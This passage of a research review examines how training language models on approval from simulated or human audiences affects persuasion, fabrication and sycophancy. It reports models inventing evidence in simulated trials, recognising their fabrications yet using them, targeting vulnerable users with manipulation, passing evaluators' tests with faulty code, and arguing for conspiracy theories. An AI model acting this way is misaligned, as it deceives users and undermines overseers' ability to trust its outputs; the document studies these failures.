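One test case shows how the stubborn juror encouraged this. George Ackerman and David Gutteridge were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In its first message, the trained Qwen3-4B, acting as prosecutor, relied mainly on real evidence, including a constable's testimony that he had found the clothes under a bed. The juror raised its estimate to 45 percent but noted that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In its next message, the prosecutor cited a handwritten confession by Gutteridge and then surveillance video from a public house, neither of which was on the list. The trial was held no later than 1913, before surveillance video existed.

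The juror had in effect described the evidence that would convince it, and the prosecutor supplied that evidence. A neutral juror needs less evidence, so real evidence is more often enough. The prosecutor also gains less from persuading a neutral juror, whose estimate can rise by only 50 points, compared with 90 for the stubborn juror. Skepticism discourages fabrication only if the audience can check what it hears.

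This juror could not check anything, and its instructions said that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever the prosecutor revealed was "always true". The probability that the audience knows the truth, as used in the earlier calculation, was therefore close to zero by design. There was also no defense lawyer to ask where the video had come from. The result is good evidence of what happens when a model can fabricate without risk, but it doesn't show how often a model would fabricate before an audience with some ability to catch it.

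The prosecutors' results look far worse than those of El and Zou, but the measures differ. One experiment counts the speeches that contain any invented number, and the other counts every fabricated claim in three long messages. The prosecutors also had a task that calls for evidence, a juror instructed to believe them, and many rounds of training rather than a single choice between two drafts. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from optimization pressure.

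### Which arguments moved the juror

Wei and colleagues sorted the prosecutors' arguments into 42 strategies and classed 11 as misaligned. These include false information, which means inventing evidence, and misrepresentation, which means distorting existing evidence. In the theft case, for example, the prosecutor claimed that only Gutteridge had access to the room with the bag, although the key was on the outside of the door. Another is belief coercion, which means telling the juror what to conclude, such as that the probability of guilt is now over 90 percent.

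To find out which strategies went with larger shifts in belief, the researchers collected 8,800 games with the stubborn juror, using models that had not been trained only on winning arguments. Some prompts gave no advice, some listed all 42 strategies, and others told the model to use just one. The researchers took the juror's final belief in each game and subtracted the typical value for that case, model and type of prompt. They made the same adjustment to the record of whether the prosecutor had used a strategy, then correlated the two.

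Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information, the strategies that became much more common during training, had some of the strongest positive correlations with the reward. Several legitimate strategies also had positive correlations, including logical appeal and anchoring (giving the juror an initial reference point). The reward therefore did not consistently favor misleading arguments over legitimate ones, and training could increase whichever kind was easier for the model to produce.

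The adjustment removes differences between cases, but the correlations still don't prove that a strategy persuaded the juror. Prosecutors might fabricate more when the juror resists, which would make fabrication look less effective than it is. Longer arguments might use more of every strategy and also persuade better, which would make every strategy look more effective than it is. Still, the rise in fabrication under training is hard to explain unless fabrication helped the prosecutor, since apart from the format bonus, the prosecutor was rewarded only for persuading the juror.

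Training raised the average number of different misaligned strategies per game by more than 25 percent, but it more than quadrupled the number of fabrications. A test that only recorded whether a model had ever fabricated would miss much of this increase, particularly in games against the stubborn juror, nearly all of which soon contained at least one fabrication.

The model that played the juror also identified the fabrications, under separate instructions to count only specific, checkable inventions, such as a named person, object, document or date, and to exclude unjustified inferences. Human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of its verdicts on the 11 misaligned strategies in a sample of 30 games. But they saw the model's verdicts before giving their own, and none of the sampled games came from a model trained purely on the juror's belief. The check gives some support to the method but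 doesn't directly confirm the count of six fabrications.

### Lying or failing to notice

Wei and colleagues call a model's false claim deception if the model recognizes that the evidence doesn't support it, and hallucination if the model fails to notice. To tell the two apart, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training, then asked the models whether each claim was a fact about the case.

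They asked the model about the claim in two ways. In the direct version, the model saw the case and its evidence outside the trial and judged the claim. In the in-role version, the model saw the conversation up to just before the fabrication. The judge then interrupted to ask about the claim, and the prosecutor had to answer truthfully for the court record.

The researchers conclude that the models' fabrications in court came from both deception and hallucination. When asked directly, the models recognized some of their claims as false, so they had the ability to avoid making them. They accepted other false claims as true, so ignorance is a plausible explanation for those.

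Fabrications from late in training were also easier to recognize as false than early ones, which suggests they had become more blatant. But models from late in training were worse than earlier versions at recognizing fabrications, even when both judged the same ones. Training on the juror's belief seems to have caused both changes.

The models also accepted more of the false claims when playing a role than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues interpret this as more hallucination under pressure. The model may instead have kept up the deception when the judge questioned it, since a prosecutor who admitted to inventing evidence would lose the case. Asking directly removes most of that incentive, though habits from training could still affect the model's answer.

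Another weakness is that every claim in this test was false. A model that had only become more inclined to answer "true" would make more errors, even if it could still tell real evidence from invented evidence as well as before. Including real items from the evidence lists would have revealed this bias, because the model would have kept accepting them while accepting more of the fabrications.

Better fact-checking might help a model that doesn't recognize its fabrications, but a model that recognizes them and uses them anyway needs an incentive to stop. The same reward produced both problems here. Wei and colleagues found that teaching a model to detect fabrications did little by itself to make it more honest.

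### How closely simulated audiences resemble people

Both experiments show what a model learns from a simulated audience. Whether it would learn the same from people depends on how closely their preferences match the simulated audience's. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabricated information, whereas GPT-4o-mini, playing a voter, had only the two speeches to read.

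El and Zou tested one of their trained models, a Llama, on 38 people. The participants compared pairs of sales pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, almost the same as its 55.9 percent win rate with simulated customers. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.6 percent of this model's pitches, so perhaps one of the 49 contained any. The participants evidently liked something about the model's writing, but this does not show that they liked its false claims.

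To support simulation, El and Zou also cite Hewitt, Ashokkumar and two co-authors (2024), who used GPT-4 to forecast the results of 70 survey experiments. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects. Training depends on the simulated audience choosing correctly between two messages about the same candidate or product. As with forecasts for campaign ads, a high correlation across experiments doesn't show that it can.

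*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgments about whether an argument would change someone's belief with outcomes that people had confirmed. All the models it covers, including the strongest, agreed only slightly with the human results. The models gave more weight than people did to credibility signals and staying on topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement.

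If Qwen3.5-35B-A3B shares this tendency, the simulated juror may have rewarded expert testimony and official-looking documents more than human jurors would. Many of the prosecutors' fabrications took these forms. In a forgery case, the trained Qwen3-8B invented a forensic document examiner, bank records and a sworn confession, then numbered them as if they continued the real evidence list. Training on human jurors' responses might encourage different faults, such as emotional exaggeration, rather than fewer faults.

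A simulated audience's response can also depend on how researchers phrase its task. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, asking models to take the perspective of an outside observer made all of them harder to persuade, though the effect varied by type of argument. The simulated voters and jurors played people making the decision themselves. A developer could therefore get a different approval signal, and perhaps a different trained model, by asking the same simulated audience to predict how someone else would react.

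### Persuasion outside the training task

A model that learns to fabricate while playing a prosecutor in simulated trials may also fabricate in other settings. This would be a concern even for a developer who might accept some fabrication in the simulated trials. Wei and colleagues trained models on criminal cases, then tested them in two other settings without further training.

In one setting, the model played a seller persuading a buyer to view a house, using known facts about five features such as a garage or a basement. In the other, it played a nutritionist persuading a patient to adopt habits that would improve their energy. Both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B fabricated substantially more in these settings than before training, and Qwen3-8B's number of fabrications more than doubled. The tendency to invent evidence that they learned in the criminal trial setting had carried over to other kinds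 of persuasion.

The new settings still resemble the old one, because in each the model has a goal, a listener to win over and a set of facts it is supposed to use. The nutrition test was also narrow, since all 28 versions used subsets of the same five statements, three true and two false. These results show that fabrication carried over from one persuasion task to another, but not that it would appear when a user asks for neutral information.

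In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on arguments for uncontroversial claims, after removing 280 deliberately deceptive arguments from the dataset. They then gave it conversations in which a simulated user doubted or rejected a claim, without telling it to persuade anyone. Another model judged whether the fine-tuned model tried to persuade the user of the claim.

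| Type of claim | Attempts before fine-tuning | Attempts after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless matters of opinion | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

In one conversation, the user saw little difference between fresh and bottled juice. The original model discussed the merits of both, while the fine-tuned model insisted that fresh juice was "simply unparalleled". That claim is harmless, but the same tendency led the fine-tuned model to argue for conspiracy theories more than twice as often as the original. In one of the few cases involving a plainly harmful act, it suggested that kidnapping and torture might sometimes be necessary to protect others.

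Training on benign persuasion was much less damaging than training on openly malicious material. When Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on answers written for an "evil" character, attempts to persuade users toward plainly harmful acts rose from zero to 82 percent. They also adjusted the original model's internal activity toward traits such as sycophancy, evil or persuasion, without changing its weights. This did not reliably make the model more inclined to persuade, so the spillover seems to have come from the fine-tuning itself.

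This experiment didn't directly test an approval signal, because no audience selected the training arguments. A model trained to imitate honest arguments can become more inclined to argue even without a reward for changing anyone's mind. A campaign or company that fine-tunes a model on its most successful messages might see a similar change, whether or not those messages are accurate.

The model also became more willing to contradict its users, which is the opposite of sycophancy. In the conspiracy conversations, the user already doubted the theory, so agreeing would have been accurate. The prosecutor earned no reward for agreeing with the simulated juror that the defendant was probably innocent. Rewarding a change of opinion encourages a model to argue against its audience's existing beliefs, whether or not they are correct, so the model is more likely to fabricate and spin than to flatter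 those beliefs.

The size of the spillover is uncertain. Chang and colleagues used one model, one persuasion dataset and one random seed, and they relied on a language model to identify persuasion attempts. They also counted only attempts to promote the stated claim, so an answer that argued against a conspiracy theory did not count. Because the fine-tuning examples all presented a claim followed by an argument about it, the model may have learned to take a side whenever a claim comes up. Fine-tuning a second model on balanced discussions of the same claims would show how much of the change came from persuasion and how much from the format.

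## Optimizing models to change real people's opinions

All the approval in those experiments came from language models. Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues measured the opinions of real people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. Across three experiments, 42,357 people in the United Kingdom took part a total of 76,977 times. Each time, they discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

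The researchers also fact-checked what the models told people. GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims, and a version of GPT-4o with web search scored each one from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On a sample of messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81 percent of claims met that threshold. This method can detect inaccurate claims, but not accurate claims presented in a misleading way.

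### A message test at every turn

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used the reward model described earlier, which predicts how much a reply will change a person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment. The reward model scored the replies, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

Using a reward model to pick the best of 12 replies is close to what a campaign does when it tests several ads and airs the winner, but the optimization pressure is greater. If the replies' true effects follow a bell curve and the reward model predicts them perfectly, the best of 12 will average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.16 for the best of five ads. The selection also happens at every turn, and the average conversation had seven turns.

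The reward model's predictions were imperfect, so the real advantage was smaller. The researchers measured it by having new participants talk to a model whose replies the reward model had shaped, then comparing their opinions with those of people who had talked to a model without it. The measured gain therefore doesn't include the luck that makes a campaign's winning ad look better than it is.

The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy. The first two rows combine results for two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B.

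| Change | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Llama-3.1-405B told to use fabricated information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Without the reward model, the open models moved opinion by about 7.3 points, so the additional 2.32 points was an increase of almost a third. Accuracy fell modestly, with about one more inaccurate claim in every 45.

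The reward model helped commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 less, adding an average of 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' replies are too similar for choosing among them to make much difference. Campaigns have the same problem when they test five nearly identical ads. All the candidate replies at a given turn also followed the same strategy instructions, so the reward model could never choose a list of statistics over a story. Choosing among replies written under different instructions would probably have increased the gain, and might also have changed how much accuracy was lost.

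The reward model was trained on opinions that people gave immediately after the message, which is also when a campaign's survey measures them. One month after the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The replies with the largest immediate effect are not necessarily the ones whose effects last, and the reward model's training data did not include later opinions.

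### Imitating successful persuasion

The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made the models more accurate but not detectably more persuasive.

Part of the explanation may be that many of the conversations the models imitated were GPT-4o's. Copying GPT-4o's habits may make a Llama model more accurate whether or not the conversations are persuasive. Fine-tuning another copy on randomly chosen GPT-4o conversations would test this. If the effects of the two methods add up, as the researchers' analysis assumes, a Llama model with both would be about 2.6 points more persuasive than the original, and its claims would be accurate about 2.7 points more often. Selecting for persuasion lowered accuracy, but something else in the training raised it by more.

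In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result for persuasion. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in three stages, first on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing requests, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the same claim. In each pair, the model learned to favor the argument that had changed readers' opinions more in an earlier study. Each of the 835 U.S. participants read texts on 10 issues from one of the three models, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source.

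Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised the average change in opinion from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale. Training on the pairs raised it only to 0.185, a difference that chance could easily explain. But each group had only about 175 people, so the true gain from the pairs could still be about three-quarters as large as the gain from fine-tuning.

Several differences could explain why imitation worked here and not in the UK experiments. The starting model had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so almost any training on orderly arguments might have helped. The pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the fine-tuning data, so training on them may have added little. Dalmiere and colleagues also used fixed texts, not conversations, and did not preregister the study. They didn't check the accuracy of the texts, so their results concern only how much each kind of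 training increases persuasiveness.

### More claims and more errors

The number of checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, and listening before arguing. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Giving models personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

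Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. On the open models, the reward model increased the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation, which at that rate would explain only about 0.35 of its 2.32-point gain. The rest presumably came from better arguments, a better fit with what the participant had just said, or something else that nobody counted.

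An instruction to use facts can also change a model's tone and the length of its messages. *Just the Facts* (2026) tests some of these influences separately in conversations meant to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Participants' belief fell about as much when the model was told only to supply relevant facts and counterarguments as when it was told to persuade. Cutting the model's messages to about half their length made no detectable difference. The effect clearly weakened only when the model was forbidden to use evidence and reasoned counterargument. Information therefore seems to cause persuasion, though the result for shorter messages suggests that adding more may not always help.

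Models were less accurate when they made more claims. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 percent were accurate. Under other strategies it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by 10 and 14 percentage points in two experiments.

To estimate the effect of using every advantage at once, the researchers predicted which combinations of model, strategy, training and personal information would persuade best, then examined the 500 conversations at the top of the list. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. They contained 22.5 claims each, 30.0 percent of them inaccurate, whereas the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16.0 percent of them inaccurate. (The preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* gave 22.1 claims and 29.7 percent.)

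A person in one of the most persuasive conversations heard about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate in an average conversation. About 35 percent of the additional claims were wrong, twice the average rate. Someone could learn more true things from the persuasive model and also come away with many more false beliefs.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

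The largest loss of accuracy in the table is between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues believe the two are the same size, so the difference probably comes from the training OpenAI gave them after they had learned to predict text. That training made the later version 3.50 points more persuasive, a larger gain than the researchers would expect from using 100 times as much computing power in the earlier stage of training.

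We can't tell from this comparison whether training on user approval caused the difference, because OpenAI didn't publish what it changed between the versions. It could have changed the raters' instructions, the written examples, the weight on users' ratings or the preferred length of answers, and any of these could make a model offer more claims. The company also had no reason to train either version to argue about British politics. A fair test would compare two copies of the model whose training differed only in the weight given to user approval.

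The open models allow that comparison, because the same model wrote the replies with and without the reward model choosing between them. In these models, selecting for persuasion lowered accuracy by 2.22 points. The 12.53-point difference shows how much a company's training choices can matter, but not which choice was responsible.

### Arguing for candidates

Opinions about candidates are often harder to change than opinions about policies, as the small effects of campaign ads suggest. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking with a language model could change voters' preferences between candidates during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The effects were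 larger than those researchers usually find for video ads.

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that in the American experiment, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris after talking for about six minutes with a model that supported her. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, and they had agreed to listen. Most voters who see a political ad get no such warning and have not agreed to listen, so a campaign could not count on the same effect from a chatbot on its website.

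The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, but those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. They did so without training that rewarded persuasion and despite instructions to be truthful. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), think models may have more accurate and useful information about one side than the other. If so, when both models are told to argue equally hard, the one with less information would run out of good material sooner.

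### Whether inaccuracy persuades

Persuasion and inaccuracy rose together in most of these comparisons. One possible reason is that people find inaccurate claims more convincing, since a model can tailor invented facts to its argument. Another is that people respond to the number of claims, and models make more errors as they add claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government institute that helped run the experiments, suggests the second explanation. A model that keeps adding facts may run out of reliable ones.

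The researchers tried to separate the two by telling Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information. The model became no more persuasive, but the instruction hardly changed its behavior, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.51 percentage points. Even at 20 claims per conversation, that is about one more inaccurate claim every two conversations. If inaccurate claims were twice as persuasive as accurate ones, persuasion would have risen by about 0.15 points, and the experiment could not have detected an effect several times that size.

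They also compared all the experimental conditions, using the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones to predict how much opinions changed. With the total held constant, each additional inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one, so the analysis compares how persuasive the two kinds are. Inaccurate claims had no significant advantage in any of the three experiments. This is better evidence than the fabrication test because accuracy varied much more, although the conditions also differed in other ways.

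*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from 18,978 further conversations. The models beat every group of human persuaders, including champion debaters who had researched the issues. The researchers then limited a model to messages about as long as a debater's, sent at about the same pace. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it no longer had an advantage over coached debaters.

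Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 percent. If people had discounted the inaccurate claims, counting only the accurate ones should have improved the prediction. Participants also seemed unable to tell when a persuader was unreliable. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of just 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

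*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes a more direct comparison, in which an assistant argued for either the right or the wrong answer to a factual question. The researchers predicted that it would persuade people more often when it argued for the right answer. They had chosen in advance to test this on conversations about questions people felt unsure about. In those conversations, the right answers had no advantage, and if anything the assistant was more persuasive when it argued for the wrong ones.

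This evidence suggests that people give accurate and inaccurate claims about the same weight. Training on opinion change can still make a model's errors more common, because selection increases any fault that appears more often in high-scoring drafts, whatever the reason. Suppose one reply makes two sound claims and another makes those two plus two more, one of which is wrong. If people respond to the number of claims, training favors the longer reply, including its error, even though nobody found the error especially convincing.

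The reason for this correlation matters. If inaccurate claims don't themselves persuade people, a developer could replace them with accurate ones without making the model less persuasive, but if they do, a more honest model will persuade less.

### The cost of requiring accuracy

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured that effect in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue either for it or against it. They used a version with its safeguards removed in the first study, the standard version in the second, and the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the third. A model with web search checked the claims and scored them out of 100. The table counts claims that scored below 40 as false.

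| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the instruction, GPT-4o was about equally good at moving people in either direction. One participant's confidence that the government controls behavior by spraying chemicals from aircraft rose from 49 to 99 percent after the standard model argued for the theory with invented evidence.

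Instructing the model to be accurate cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by nearly two-thirds but barely affected its power to debunk them, because almost all the theories were false (the fact-checking model classified 91 percent that way).

This seems to contradict the idea that only the number of claims matters. The model made about 12 relevant claims per conversation in both the second and third studies. But when it argued for a theory, false claims fell from about 2.9 to 0.7, and the effect on belief fell by more than seven points. If the false claims explain the whole drop, each one added over three points more than the claim that replaced it. In the UK experiments, an additional claim of any kind added about 0.3 points.

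Some of the loss probably has other causes. A model trying to be accurate may also admit that the evidence is weak, mention the official explanation or argue less forcefully. Claims that were misleading but not plainly false would also have become rarer, since the average accuracy score of the model's arguments for the theories rose from 67.5 to 85.6. The second and third studies also recruited participants separately. An experiment that changed only individual claims and kept the rest of each conversation the same would give a cleaner estimate.

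The two sets of results may differ because true evidence is easier to find for some conclusions than for others. On most political issues, each side has plenty of true facts to offer, so a persuader can usually find an accurate claim that works as well as a false one. Far fewer true facts support a false conspiracy theory, so false claims would add much more to persuasion there. If a model were rewarded for changing minds, false claims would increase its reward most when it was arguing for a wrong conclusion.

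### Why simulated jurors responded differently

The same reasoning helps explain why simulated jurors' belief in a defendant's guilt rose more when the prosecutor used false information. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, and anything beyond it counted as fabrication. If the juror wanted a confession and the list contained none, no accurate claim could substitute for it. A model arguing about housing policy, by contrast, could draw on its training for another true statistic.

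The juror's gullibility is a less convincing explanation than it first appears. The juror believed the fabrications because it was instructed to, but people without such instructions also had trouble noticing inaccurate claims. They might find it easier to notice the prosecutors' more blatant inventions, such as surveillance video in a historical trial.

The two analyses also measured different things. Wei and colleagues didn't hold the total number of claims constant, so part of the apparent advantage of fabrication could come from making more claims. In the UK experiments too, the most persuasive conditions contained more inaccurate claims, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Repeating the analysis of the 8,800 trial games with the same adjustment would show how much of the disagreement remains.

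Human and simulated audiences differ in more than how they weigh novelty and credibility. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* reports that people respond more to assertive language, while models respond more to formatting. A numbered list of invented documents might therefore impress a simulated juror more than a human one.

The simulated audience can also change what a persuader learns. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compares persuaders trained on two simulated audiences. One audience updated its beliefs strictly by the rules of probability, and the other was a mixture that weighed evidence in different ways. Persuaders trained on the mixture changed beliefs more in new cases. Examples suggest that they learned to stress causes, anticipate objections and handle weak evidence more carefully, none of which requires making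 anything up.

The same researchers used records of 56,623 Old Bailey cases to estimate how real courts had weighed evidence, then gave simulated judges those tendencies. These judges matched real verdicts better than judges given only a written persona. Developers could run a similar check before training on a simulated audience, but agreement with verdicts in honest trials would not show how the audience reacts to invented evidence. Testing that would require people to read the trained prosecutors' messages and estimate guilt themselves.

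### How people rated the model that misled them

Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with its safeguards removed, changed beliefs by similar amounts whether it promoted a conspiracy theory or debunked one. But participants rated the model more favorably when it had promoted the theory. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), said it had told them more that was new to them, and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more, and they did not rate the model as more biased.

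Costello and colleagues suggest that the model seemed friendlier when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it because participants had chosen theories they already found partly credible. Promoting the theory supported their suspicions instead of challenging them. There may be a simpler reason the new information appealed to participants, since people are less likely to have heard a claim that the model has just made up.

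A developer who compared the two sets of conversations by opinion change would have found little difference. The conversations that misled people would have scored higher on argument quality, but participants gave those ratings before they learned that the model had deceived them. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

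## Whether human ratings teach models to agree

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (October 2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested the idea that assistants flatter people because raters reward it. They found sycophancy in five assistants trained on human feedback, so they examined the feedback itself. They took pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had picked the more helpful response, and described how the responses in each pair differed. They then used a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those differences.

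Other things being equal, raters were somewhat more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. Such a match was consistently among the best predictors of their choices, although they also favored truthful responses. Both raters and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Optimizing responses against a reward model could increase several forms of sycophancy.

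A response that agrees with the user may simply be right, however. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined HH-RLHF, separating agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They also examined Community Alignment, the dataset of judgments from five countries, and votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. It matched human graders about 92 percent of the time.

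| Compared with the rejected response, the preferred one was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Lead for agreement, valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Lead for agreement, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

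Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59 percent of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52 percent in Community Alignment. Some of that preference is justified, because some of the users were right. But even if agreement wins mostly when the user is right, a model trained on these comparisons may still learn to agree with users who are wrong.

The worst figure comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23 points. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favor agreement most when the answer agrees with them. The three datasets also differ in their questions, their raters and the models that wrote the responses, so the comparison can't confirm the conjecture.

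### Learning from people who miss mistakes

Ratings can also mislead a model when raters want the truth but can't recognize it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, then checked their verdicts against the known correct answers. The researchers used ordinary training, rather than the deliberately exploitable rewards of earlier experiments, to see whether the problem would arise without anyone intending it.

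On a programming task, the evaluators wrote their own tests to check each program. After RLHF, the model wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed all these tests. Its programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

Selection can explain part of a rise in the share of faulty programs that people approve, even if the model makes no attempt to deceive them. Suppose half of a model's faulty programs have an obvious bug and half have a hidden one, and evaluators catch every obvious bug but no hidden ones. Before training, they approve half of the faulty programs. If training removes the programs they rejected, they will approve every faulty program that remains. The model is now more accurate overall, but people's approval can no longer be used to tell whether a program works.

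*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) studied approval from users instead of evaluators. Williams and Carroll trained models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, a stand-in for the thumbs-up ratings that companies collect. Some of these users were vulnerable to manipulation and gave manipulative responses good ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

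An average over all users would hide this. Suppose a manipulative reply scores one point more than an honest one with the 2 percent of users who are vulnerable, and one point less with the rest. Manipulation then scores 0.96 points lower on average, so the approval signal seems to favor honesty. But a model that can tell the users apart still scores higher by manipulating the vulnerable ones. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 percent chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

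Williams and Carroll simulated the users, so their experiment shows what a model learns if such users exist and reveal themselves in conversation, but not how many real users are like that.

### Separating influence from firmness

If approval training causes sycophancy, models that have not yet had that training should not be sycophantic. Early tests gave conflicting results. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

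In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of sycophancy by testing models at each available stage of training. They used 13 checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from five families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The base model in each family has only learned to predict text, and all training after that is called post-training. Tülu-3 starts from the Llama-3.1 base model.

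Yao and colleagues could also test OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 after supervised fine-tuning and again after direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of responses, as RLHF does, but has no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

Each checkpoint answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets. It saw every question once on its own and then with an added sentence that named one of the options, such as "I think the answer is B." Forty such sentences varied who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how forcefully they spoke. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each letter, which let them measure two things:

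firmness = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = firmness without the claim − firmness with the claim

A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its original firmness. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80 percent and a wrong one 10 percent. Its firmness is ln 8, or about 2.1, so a claim with a push of 2.5 makes the wrong answer more likely than the correct one. If post-training changes the probabilities to 99 percent and 0.1 percent, firmness rises to 6.9, and the same push leaves the correct answer about 80 times as likely as the wrong one. The model then changes its answer less often, even though the claim still shifts the log-odds by the same amount.

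Post-training made the models much firmer. The lead of a model's answer over the runner-up grew by a factor of 2 to 20, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, Mistral got 58 percent right both before and after. A model that becomes firmer without becoming more accurate is harder to talk out of its answers, whether they are right or wrong.

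When the claim came with the question, post-trained models changed their answers less often than their base models did, but the claims influenced them at least as much. Counting only changed answers would therefore make it look as if post-training had reduced sycophancy.

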